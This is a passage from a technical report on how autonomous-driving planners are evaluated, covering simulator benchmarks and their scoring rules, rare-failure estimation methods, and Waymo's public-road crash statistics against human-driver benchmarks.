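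nuPlan, the source of the drives behind Chang and Ahmed's clearance certificates, includes a closed-loop simulator. It starts from a recorded moment, lets the planner drive for 15 seconds and asks for a new plan ten times a second. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple distance-keeping rule. The planner receives the true positions of everything around it, so nuPlan can't test planners that need camera images. Its closed-loop score multiplies penalties for serious failures by a weighted average of other qualities, such as progress and comfort.

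*NAVSIM* (2024) applies almost the same formula to camera-based planners. The planner receives real sensor data from one recorded moment and outputs a single four-second plan. A simulated car then follows that plan while all other road users move as recorded. The planner gets no feedback from the simulation, so this is still open-loop testing, but the score depends on the simulated consequences instead of the distance from the human driver's path.

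Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interactive situation. It runs in CARLA, a simulator that draws its streets with computer graphics. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the benchmark's driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The success rate is the share of routes completed with no infractions.

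AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, renders camera images from three-dimensional reconstructions of real drives. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) describes the scoring rule of AlpaSim's 2026 public challenge. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more sideways from its route. Otherwise the score is p/0.8, capped at 1, where p is the car's progress as a share of the recorded driver's. NVIDIA reports 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super in closed-loop simulation, which must come from a different formula because it exceeds this cap.

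The table applies the three rules to runs with a single fault, with all scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Fault in an otherwise perfect run | NAVSIM (first version) | Bench2Drive | AlpaSim challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Runs a red light | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Makes half the expected progress | 79 | 50 | 62.5 |

In Bench2Drive, a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route gets the same driving score as one that stops safely halfway.

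### Taking NAVSIM's score apart

The first version of NAVSIM's score for one scene is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Either failure can therefore reduce the whole score to 0. The other three terms only contribute to a weighted average. TTC falls from 1 to 0 if the car comes too close in time to hitting another vehicle, EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. A plan that is perfect except for a near miss still scores 7/12, or 58 points.

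Averaging over scenes also hides some collisions. A planner that scores 95 in 95% of scenes and 0 in the rest because it causes collisions averages 90.25, which ranks it above a planner that scores 90 everywhere and never collides. Published results show the same pattern. In Wang and colleagues' collection, the planner DriveSuprim beats SafeDrive by 93.5 to 91.6 because it makes better progress, although it loses 1.4 points on the collision term and SafeDrive loses 0.5. On NAVSIM's 12,000 test scenes, 1.4 points is about 170 collisions, or more if some were with static objects.

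The score excludes certain rear-end collisions and collisions that happen while the car is stationary, so a planner that brakes hard for an imaginary pedestrian may be hit from behind without losing points. The first version also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs.

Progress is relative to PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that Chang and Ahmed also used. PDM-Closed receives the true positions of other road users and uses this scoring formula to select among its candidate trajectories, so its high scores are partly circular.

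Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a second version, which penalises running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports that wrong-way travel of less than 2 metres is not penalised, 2 to 6 metres halves the score, and more than 6 metres reduces it to zero. The new version also ignores any violation the human driver committed in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for crossing the centre line to pass a stopped van, but it also exempts bad habits learned from human drivers, which makes the exemption large for planners trained by imitation.

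### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

A planner's distance from the human driver's path poorly predicts its closed-loop driving performance. Wang and colleagues compared this error with Bench2Drive's driving score for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. The planner with the smallest error had the second-lowest driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners in nuPlan and found almost no relationship. NVIDIA reports an error of this kind, 0.911 metres, for Alpamayo 2 Super.

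NAVSIM's score does better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score over eight planners, though with so few planners the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a one-stage NAVSIM test and nuPlan's closed-loop score, which rose to 0.89 when they added a second stage. In the second stage, the planner receives images rendered from positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and positions closer to where the planner's first plan led get more weight. The test therefore checks whether the planner can recover from its own small errors, and it takes about 13 plans per scene instead of 80. But NAVSIM and nuPlan share most of their scoring formula, so 0.89 measures how well a short test predicts a longer one under nearly the same rules.

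Gao and colleagues found much less agreement when they ran published planners in AlpaSim and in HUGSIM, another simulator built from reconstructed drives.

| Planner | NAVSIM (first version) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |
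| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 |

*Driving on Registers* (2026) presents DrivoR and describes its result on NAVSIM, where human drivers score 94.8, as close to human level. In AlpaSim, however, DrivoR scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes. Across all six planners, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and AlpaSim scores is −0.6.

Training probably explains much of that reversal. The two best planners in AlpaSim had trained there, and the others had not. On HUGSIM, where Lao Siji hadn't trained either, it only ties with WA-JEPA. Still, some of its skill transferred. Lao Siji is a retrained version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and scores far better than openpilot in both simulators. These results suggest that a correlation found with one group of planners may not hold for another, and that two closed-loop simulators can rank planners differently.

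The individual terms also differ in how well they predict Bench2Drive's driving score. Across Wang and colleagues' eight planners, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that score, while the collision term had only 0.45, partly because it varied so little, from 97.8 to 99.5. Wang and colleagues also note that SafeDrive had the best collision term but came fifth in Bench2Drive, which they attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because the Bench2Drive results they compare come from a protocol that reports slow driving separately.

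### From the simulator to the road

Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads. The most direct evidence on whether simulated results predict real ones comes from NVIDIA's *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which paired real drives with simulations of the same situations. It reports that adding the simulated results made estimates of average real-world performance more precise, which works only if the simulated and real results are correlated.

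They use such pairs to reduce the amount of road testing, with the estimate

road average + β × (average of extra simulations − average of paired simulations),

where β depends on the correlation. For example, suppose the closest distance to another road user averages 2.0 metres over 100 road drives, 2.2 metres in simulations of those drives and 2.5 metres in 10,000 further simulations. The 100 drives were evidently harder than usual. If β is 0.9, the estimate rises to 2.27 metres. A constant bias in the simulator cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. If the correlation were 0.9, about 207 road drives with 10,000 extra simulations would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 road drives alone.

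Crash rates are much harder to estimate with simulation. If a simulator reproduces half of the real crashes and adds an equal number of false ones, the correlation between simulated and real crashes is about 0.5, so simulation saves at most a quarter of the road driving. Engineers would also need many real crashes to measure that correlation. Luo and colleagues treat rare events as a separate problem.

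A simulator can be unrealistic in its images, its traffic or its model of the car. Cao and colleagues tested the images by running a planner trained only on real data on both the original photographs and rendered copies. Its accuracy at labelling the scene fell from 46.0 on the photographs to 37.6 on the copies, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Rendering therefore did little harm to driving on average, although the planner could still fail in different scenes on rendered images than on real ones.

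Traffic in AlpaSim's challenge repeats its recorded movements, so no other driver brakes to let the car in. The simulator's model of the car can also cause failures. Gao and colleagues found that when a plan demanded harder braking than the brakes could deliver, AlpaSim's controller steered instead, and the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes. A real car with a different controller might have stopped late instead of spinning.

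### Tests that change one thing

A planner may do well in a simulator because it has memorised the situations it trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this in CARLA with 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes one element of it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the cones from a construction site. *BLUE* (2026) gives the benchmark's measure of relative change as 100 × (shifted score − familiar score) / familiar score.

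| Planner | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

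The average success rate of the seven learned planners fell by 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8%. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert, which knows the true state of the simulation, to handle the new situations, and its results show that the changed routes are solvable.

Of the seven, Gerstenecker and colleagues describe only Orion as having a generative planner. Its performance dropped the least between the familiar routes and the changed ones, but it had already failed on nearly half the familiar routes, and it still did worse than four of the others on the changed ones. Results from one planner are not enough to tell whether generative planners cope better with unfamiliar situations.

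Individual failures are more informative than the average scores. At one kind of construction site, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were gone and only the large warning sign remained. It had apparently learned to change lane for cones rather than for a blocked lane. Better perception would not have helped, because PlanT 2.0 already receives the true position of every object. When a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, blocked the way, the scores of the four strongest planners all fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo, a vision-language planner, hit pedestrians walking in its lane in 87% of runs, and its written commentary often referred to a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

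NAVSIM's second stage is another controlled test, because it changes the car's position in a familiar scene. With the new positions, the planner from the rendering check fell from 61.0 to 44.2 in driving score, but its accuracy at labelling the scene hardly changed. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from planning.

### The leading results and their gaps

In Wang and colleagues' collection, compiled in May 2026, the diffusion planner DiffRefiner has the highest Bench2Drive success rate, 71.4%. SparseDriveV2, which scores candidate trajectories, has the highest driving score, 89.15 against DiffRefiner's 87.10. This two-point difference means little because the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs. On the harder second version of NAVSIM, PDM-Closed led in March 2026 with 56.6, followed by DrivoR with 54.5. Lao Siji came third in AlpaSim's 2026 challenge. It averaged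 0.907 on 433 scenes that Gao and colleagues used during development, but scored zero in about 35 of them (8%).

Even the best of these planners fail far too often for a driverless car, and the tests are short. Fail2Drive's 200 routes total about 44 kilometres, a tiny fraction of the distance needed to compare crash rates on roads.

The scores also measure each system as a whole. Lao Siji, for example, relies on a rule-based layer that limits its speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed that limit, the number of scenes with a score of zero rose from 35 to 103. A collision measure can also be misleading on its own. On HUGSIM, openpilot had the best collision score because it often stalled, and it completed only 22% of its routes.

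Generative planners sample their plans, so the same scene can turn out differently from run to run. One run per scene is enough to estimate average performance over many scenes, but finding the dangerous scenes requires repeated runs with different random seeds.

### Estimating rare failures

Suppose a planner fails in one of every 100,000 encounters. If an engineer runs N ordinary simulations, the relative standard error of the estimated failure probability P is about

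1/√(P·N).

An error of 10% requires P·N to be 100, or about 100 failures in 10 million simulations. At 15 seconds each, the simulations add up to nearly five years of simulated driving.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. If real traffic produces situation x with probability p(x) and the test program produces it with probability q(x), the estimate is

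P ≈ (1/N) Σ failure(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where failure(x) is 1 if the planner fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the likelihood weight.

For example, suppose all failures happen when the vehicle ahead brakes very hard, which real drivers do in one encounter in 10,000, and the planner then crashes 10% of the time. The engineer makes the vehicle brake hard in half of the simulations. About 5% of the runs now end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 0.05 × 0.0002, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate of 0.0001 × 0.1. It takes about 1,900 simulations to reach the same 10% error, over 5,000 times fewer.

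The engineer can miss failures that the proposal distribution q makes rarer. Suppose the planner also hits pedestrians who step out from behind vans, in one encounter in 10,000, so its true failure rate is 11 times what the engineer thinks. Because the test program concentrates on hard braking, it produces these pedestrians only a hundredth as often as real traffic does. The chance of seeing even one such crash in 1,900 runs is about 0.2%, so the engineer will almost certainly report one failure in 100,000 with a narrow error range. If one of these crashes does occur, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about one in 19.

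Drawing a tenth of the situations from ordinary traffic would prevent such jumps, because no weight could then exceed 10. It still wouldn't find the problem quickly, since a pedestrian crash would appear only about once in 100,000 runs. The weights also depend on p(x), the model of real traffic. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as the engineer assumed, the estimate will be a tenth of the true value, however many simulations the engineer runs. For a generative planner, x also includes the planner's random noise, so the engineer must either draw the noise from its usual distribution or include it in the weights.

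### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for the planner to fail. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Researchers first developed the method for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and later applied it to cars.

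If the disturbances are Gaussian, the penalty for a sequence of them is half the sum of their squares, measured in standard deviations. One disturbance of 4 standard deviations has a penalty of 8, while four disturbances of 1.5 each have a total penalty of 4.5, which makes the second sequence about 33 times as likely (e^3.5). The program would therefore rank a pedestrian who drifts slightly off course four times above one who suddenly leaps into the road. Engineers can learn a lot from such a failure, but the search doesn't provide a failure rate, and if it finds no failures, it may have missed some.

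In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at the right moments. Because nearly all driving is uneventful and useless for this training, they removed the uneventful moments from the data and connected the critical ones. They then used likelihood weights to correct for the extra danger, so that they could still estimate the crash rate. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, including tests in which a real car on a track reacted to simulated traffic.

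Researchers often train this kind of test traffic against a simple driving model that stands in for the planner, but the two may have different weaknesses. Generative planners in particular may fail in ways that look nothing like the simple model's failures. Later methods therefore use results from the planner itself, as they come in, to adjust the traffic or to correct the estimate with control variates like those in *Sim2Val*. These changes help only once the tests have produced some of the planner's own failures.

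### Generated worlds as test environments

A world model is a network that predicts, often as video, how a scene will change in response to what the car does. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) survey the use of world models and diffusion models to create test scenarios in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*. They note that older methods often produce little variety and unrealistic dangerous situations. *DriveArena* (2024), an early simulator of this type, describes the trade-off between letting developers edit scenes freely and keeping those scenes close to real data.

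The main advantage of world models over reconstruction is that they can simulate a wider range of situations. A world model can generate what the cameras would see if the car swerved two lanes across, and it can add rain or a child to the scene. Using reconstruction, Cao and colleagues placed the car no more than 2 metres to the side of the recorded path, discarded scenes that rendered badly and needed one to two hours of computing for each scene.

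Realism needs checking at several levels. Image comparisons, like those Cao and colleagues ran between rendered and real views, test only appearance. Giving a planner real and generated versions of the same scene tests whether it drives the same way in both. Neither test checks whether the scene then develops realistically. If a cyclist passes behind a van and the world model fails to show the cyclist coming out, every image may look convincing, but the test will miss a possible collision. Engineers also need to compare how often events happen in simulation and in real traffic. Generated scenes seldom come with a reliable probability of occurring there, so there may be no valid likelihood weights, and the tests then yield a list of failures but no failure rate.

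The most serious risk is a blind spot shared by the planner and the world model, which may have learned from the same recordings. Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves a person lying in the road, and the planner fails in half of them. If the recordings contain almost no such people, the world model might generate only one such person per 100,000 encounters. The simulated failure rate from this cause would then be five per million encounters, when the real rate is 500 per million. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

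Using a third network to judge the results may not help, since the uncalibrated monitors that Marques and colleagues tested did badly on situations that included Fail2Drive's walls and pedestrians in the lane. Hand-designed scenes, as in Fail2Drive, provide an independent check, as do real crashes and near misses that neither network trained on. A developer can recreate the start of each crash or near miss in the world model, rerun the planner that was driving at the time, and count how often the same failure occurs.

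## Crash records from public roads

Crash records from public roads avoid the main weakness of simulation because the traffic, weather and pedestrians are real. An analyst counts a fleet's crashes, divides by the miles driven and compares the result with the rate for human drivers. Waymo provides the most detailed public record, on its Safety Impact hub web page. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

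### Counting the same crashes

Robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes, including minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In 41% of the Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Most data on human drivers come from police reports, which leave out many small collisions, so comparing the two directly would make robotaxis look worse than they are.

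Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause any injury, a serious injury or death, or an airbag deployment. It includes injuries to people outside its cars and counts crashes regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was properly parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either. This makes the comparison fair, but if a Waymo car brakes oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash isn't counted.

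A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts the fleet's own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers rather than the number of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash figure would make a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

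Police also never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, according to NHTSA. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate to account for these, counting every 68 police-reported crashes as 100. Without the correction, the human rate in the latest comparison would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashed vehicles per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction uses a national estimate, but underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

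### Matching the roads and the hours

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and excludes freeways. Waymo then weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million miles in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles. For a robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown, the weighted benchmark is 5.2. If the fleet crashes 3 times per million miles, its rate equals the county average but is 42% lower than the human rate on the same mix of streets.

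Waymo matches its human benchmark to the areas where its cars drive, not their routes, and the hub doesn't adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) therefore overstated the match when it described the benchmark as human drivers "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, added a time-of-day adjustment using traffic counts from the data company Inrix. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night and in dense areas than people do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population, depending on the outcome.

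The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo's cars with the traffic they join rather than with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Airbag crashes are a useful check on this because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

### Waymo's results

The table compares the hub's figures through June 2026 with those from the study by Scanlon and colleagues, which covered 127 million miles through September 2025. The hub shows its confidence intervals only as graphs, so the intervals in the fourth column are calculated from the approximate crash counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

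| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) | Reduction with hours matched (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) | 90% (78–100%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) | 86% (80–93%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) | 82% (77–88%) |

These reductions are much too large to be due to chance. An error in the benchmark could change their size, but the benchmark's human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage in injuries to disappear.

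The average covers large differences between cities and types of crash. Waymo's injury rate was 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Much of that gap comes from the benchmarks, which are 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, but Waymo's own rate was also higher in Los Angeles, at 0.86 against 0.67. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, a 96% reduction. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found the same reduction over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the benchmark and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The hub doesn't separate the cases in which another driver hit the Waymo car from those in which the Waymo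 car hit someone else.

Waymo's researchers did nearly all of this analysis. They published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation. The mileage comes from the company, but a 10% error in it would barely affect an 82% reduction. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This is a valuable check because insurance data have different flaws from police reports, though Waymo's involvement means it isn't fully independent.

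Understanding AI examined individual crashes instead of rates. Of the 45 most serious Waymo crashes over several months to mid-2025, the one it considered most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. This supports Waymo's case, but it is one outlet's judgement. In his Streetsblog USA article *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner of the campaign group Families for Safe Streets accepts that the early data are promising but wants more independent verification.

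### Why other companies are harder to compare

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. NHTSA's crash reports give the number of crashes but not the miles. Waymo publishes its driverless miles for each city and for small areas within each city, so its crash rates can be calculated and compared.

Tesla's published crash rates for customers' cars describe a person and a driver-assistance system together, because the person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. When Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the car, so those miles aren't driverless in Waymo's sense. Outsiders can't tell how many crashes the employee prevented. Tesla also withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in its 2025 reports to NHTSA.

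Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Young fleets have driven too few miles to give a precise estimate of their crash rates. A fleet with 2 million driverless miles and no airbag crashes could still have a true rate of up to 1.5 per million miles, only slightly below the human benchmark of 1.61.

Chinese operators such as Baidu announce their total distances and numbers of rides, but NHTSA's reporting order doesn't apply to driving in China. The distances can't be turned into a comparable crash rate without a list of crashes with common definitions and a human benchmark for the same streets.

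Companies testing with a safety driver in California have also had to report disengagements, in which the driver takes over from the system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using the number of disengagements to measure safety. The count includes takeovers by nervous drivers when there is no danger, and omits real hazards that an inattentive driver misses and that happen to pass without harm. As the system improves, drivers may pay less attention, so disengagements can fall faster than the danger does. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less.

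### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and the hardest to measure. Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none is

e^(−rN).

If a fleet drives N miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its fatal crash rate is the rate at which the probability of seeing no fatal crash drops to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/N. For a fleet with 100 million miles and no fatal crash, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

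Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation popularized this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a fleet was at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which would require 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an estimated rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require about 303 million.

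Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't show parity, even though they almost equal the required distance, because that distance assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. This death has to be counted even though the Waymo was stationary, because the comparison ignores fault for human drivers. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and the required distance rises to 431 million miles.

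The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a city fleet, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Showing that a fleet is modestly better than human drivers takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles for a fleet with a death rate 20% lower. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 43 deaths and human drivers 54. A count of 43 typically varies by 6 or 7 through chance, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. At Waymo's current rate of about 51 million miles a quarter, driving 272 million miles would take 16 months and 5 billion would take about 25 years.

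### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats a carefully verified car and an untested one alike. Zhao and colleagues wanted to give credit for evidence gathered before the road tests without letting developers assume too much. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an analyst must state how likely every possible failure rate is, and with so few deaths, a careless choice can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers". Of all the distributions that fit this belief, the analyst uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

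For a record without deaths, the worst case has a simple form. The car either just meets the goal ε, with probability θ, or is very slightly worse than the required rate p, because that is the kind of bad car that takes longest to expose. After N miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the requirement is at least

θ·e^(−εN) / (θ·e^(−εN) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pN)).

If p is the 2013 human rate and ε is one hundredth of p, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles when θ = 90% and 476 million when θ = 10%. The second figure is well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

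The result depends heavily on θ. At 50%, the formula requires about 273 million miles, and an assessor who starts out 95% confident requires almost none. Starting at 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety subsystem simple enough to verify with conventional methods, and Pek and Althoff's checker plays this role. But a proof about the checker can't fully justify 90%, because the proof doesn't cover perception. The method is also much stricter than Kalra and Paddock's once people have died. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

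### Old miles and new software

A fleet accumulates its mileage under many versions of its software. The developer may have retrained the planner several times, and retraining can change all of a network's weights. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. It points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's effect on road safety so far, but a regulator deciding on next month's release needs to know how safe that particular version will be.

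Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and an assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. Before any driving, the worst case gives a probability of 89% that both versions meet the goal, 10% that both are slightly worse than human drivers, and 1% that the old version is excellent and the new one is not. The old version's miles cut the 10% to about 5%, but they can't reduce the 1%, because an excellent old version would have produced the same record. Confidence that the new version meets the goal is then about 94%, and another 19 million miles without a death raise it to 95%.

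| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch. That earlier calculation assumed a 90% belief that the old version met the goal, whereas this one assumes only a belief about how the new version compares with the old. A developer with separate evidence for the new version, such as a verified checker that hasn't changed, could need fewer miles.

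For a retrained generative planner, 99% would be hard to defend, because nobody can tell from its weights which situations it will handle differently. Running both versions in the same simulations helps, to the extent that the simulator can be trusted. Zhao and colleagues note that a falling failure rate over many updates doesn't mean that each update was an improvement, and the forecast wouldn't reflect a bad update until the next failure.

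Rates of less severe crashes can be estimated much sooner. The March 2026 edition of Waymo's hub covered 220.6 million miles, so subtracting it from the June edition roughly isolates the 51 million miles in between. Those miles added about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before, though the drop could be chance. The cumulative number of serious-injury crashes didn't rise, so the 3/N rule puts the upper limit for the quarter at 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. That limit is provisional because Waymo counts a serious injury only once it has the police report.

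A developer could use injury crashes to monitor each release. At Waymo's present rate, 15 million miles, or about four weeks of driving, should produce 10 injury crashes. If the developer investigates whenever there are 16 or more, it will investigate an unchanged fleet about 5% of the time and a fleet whose crash rate has doubled about 84% of the time. This test would not work for serious-injury crashes, because 15 million miles should produce only 0.17. Small counts can also mislead. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles. That is lower than today's 0.67, but it is based on only three crashes.

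### A record of the whole vehicle

Even a perfect crash rate for a single release wouldn't measure the planner alone, because crashes also depend on the rest of the system and on which streets the company chooses. Waymo's cars rely on lidar, radar, detailed maps, remote staff who answer the cars' queries in ambiguous situations, and an onboard checker that Waymo calls a "hard backstop".

Suppose the planner proposes one dangerous trajectory every 1,000 miles and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those. The car then crashes once in a million miles. If a new planner proposes dangerous trajectories twice as often and a new checker misses only one in 2,000, the crash rate stays the same, but the fleet's safety depends more on the checker. A developer who moved the new planner to a car with a weaker checker would see an unexpected rise in crashes. Publishing the checker's override rate along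 with the crash rate would reveal the change.

Conversely, the wheel that came off counts against Waymo's record, though no planner could have prevented it. Waymo's record also doesn't show that generative planners in general are safe. Another company's planner may have different training data, no lidar and no comparable checker. Even for Waymo's own planner, the hub leaves out freeway driving.

### Repeated failures behind a low average

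In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software that December. None of the passes injured anyone, so the rates in the table don't reflect them. An earlier recall, in May 2025, followed a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains, also without injuries.

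These failures matter more than their effect on the average suggests, because cars with the same software may all make the same mistake whenever they meet the same situation, and a child may be crossing one of those times. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but they make their mistakes independently of each other. The incidents don't establish that the planner was at fault, since a perception error or wrong advice from remote staff could have had the same result.

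A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. Twenty illegal passes would be a 1% failure rate in 2,000 encounters but 10% in 200, and crash data don't include the number of encounters. Flooded roads and freeway construction zones also need separate measures, because a car that stalls in floodwater may not have crashed, and the hub's comparison excludes freeways. Families for Safe Streets wants regulators to require that robotaxis be ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any operational design domain. The second condition would catch such problems only if the domains were narrow enough. A domain as broad as "city streets in daylight" would still average failures around school buses with all the other driving on those streets.

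Waymo could send the school bus fix to its whole fleet as a software update, far faster than retraining thousands of human drivers. But the fix was a new release, so the evidence that it worked had to come from new encounters with school buses rather than the millions of miles the fleet had driven on earlier software.

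## Safety cases and official approval

A corrected release has driven almost no miles when someone has to decide whether it may carry passengers, so the decision has to rest on other evidence. Each kind of evidence is incomplete. A proof about the checker does not cover the cameras, and a simulator contains only the behaviour that its designers or its training data put there. A safety case combines the available evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and vehicle regulators are now asking for them too.

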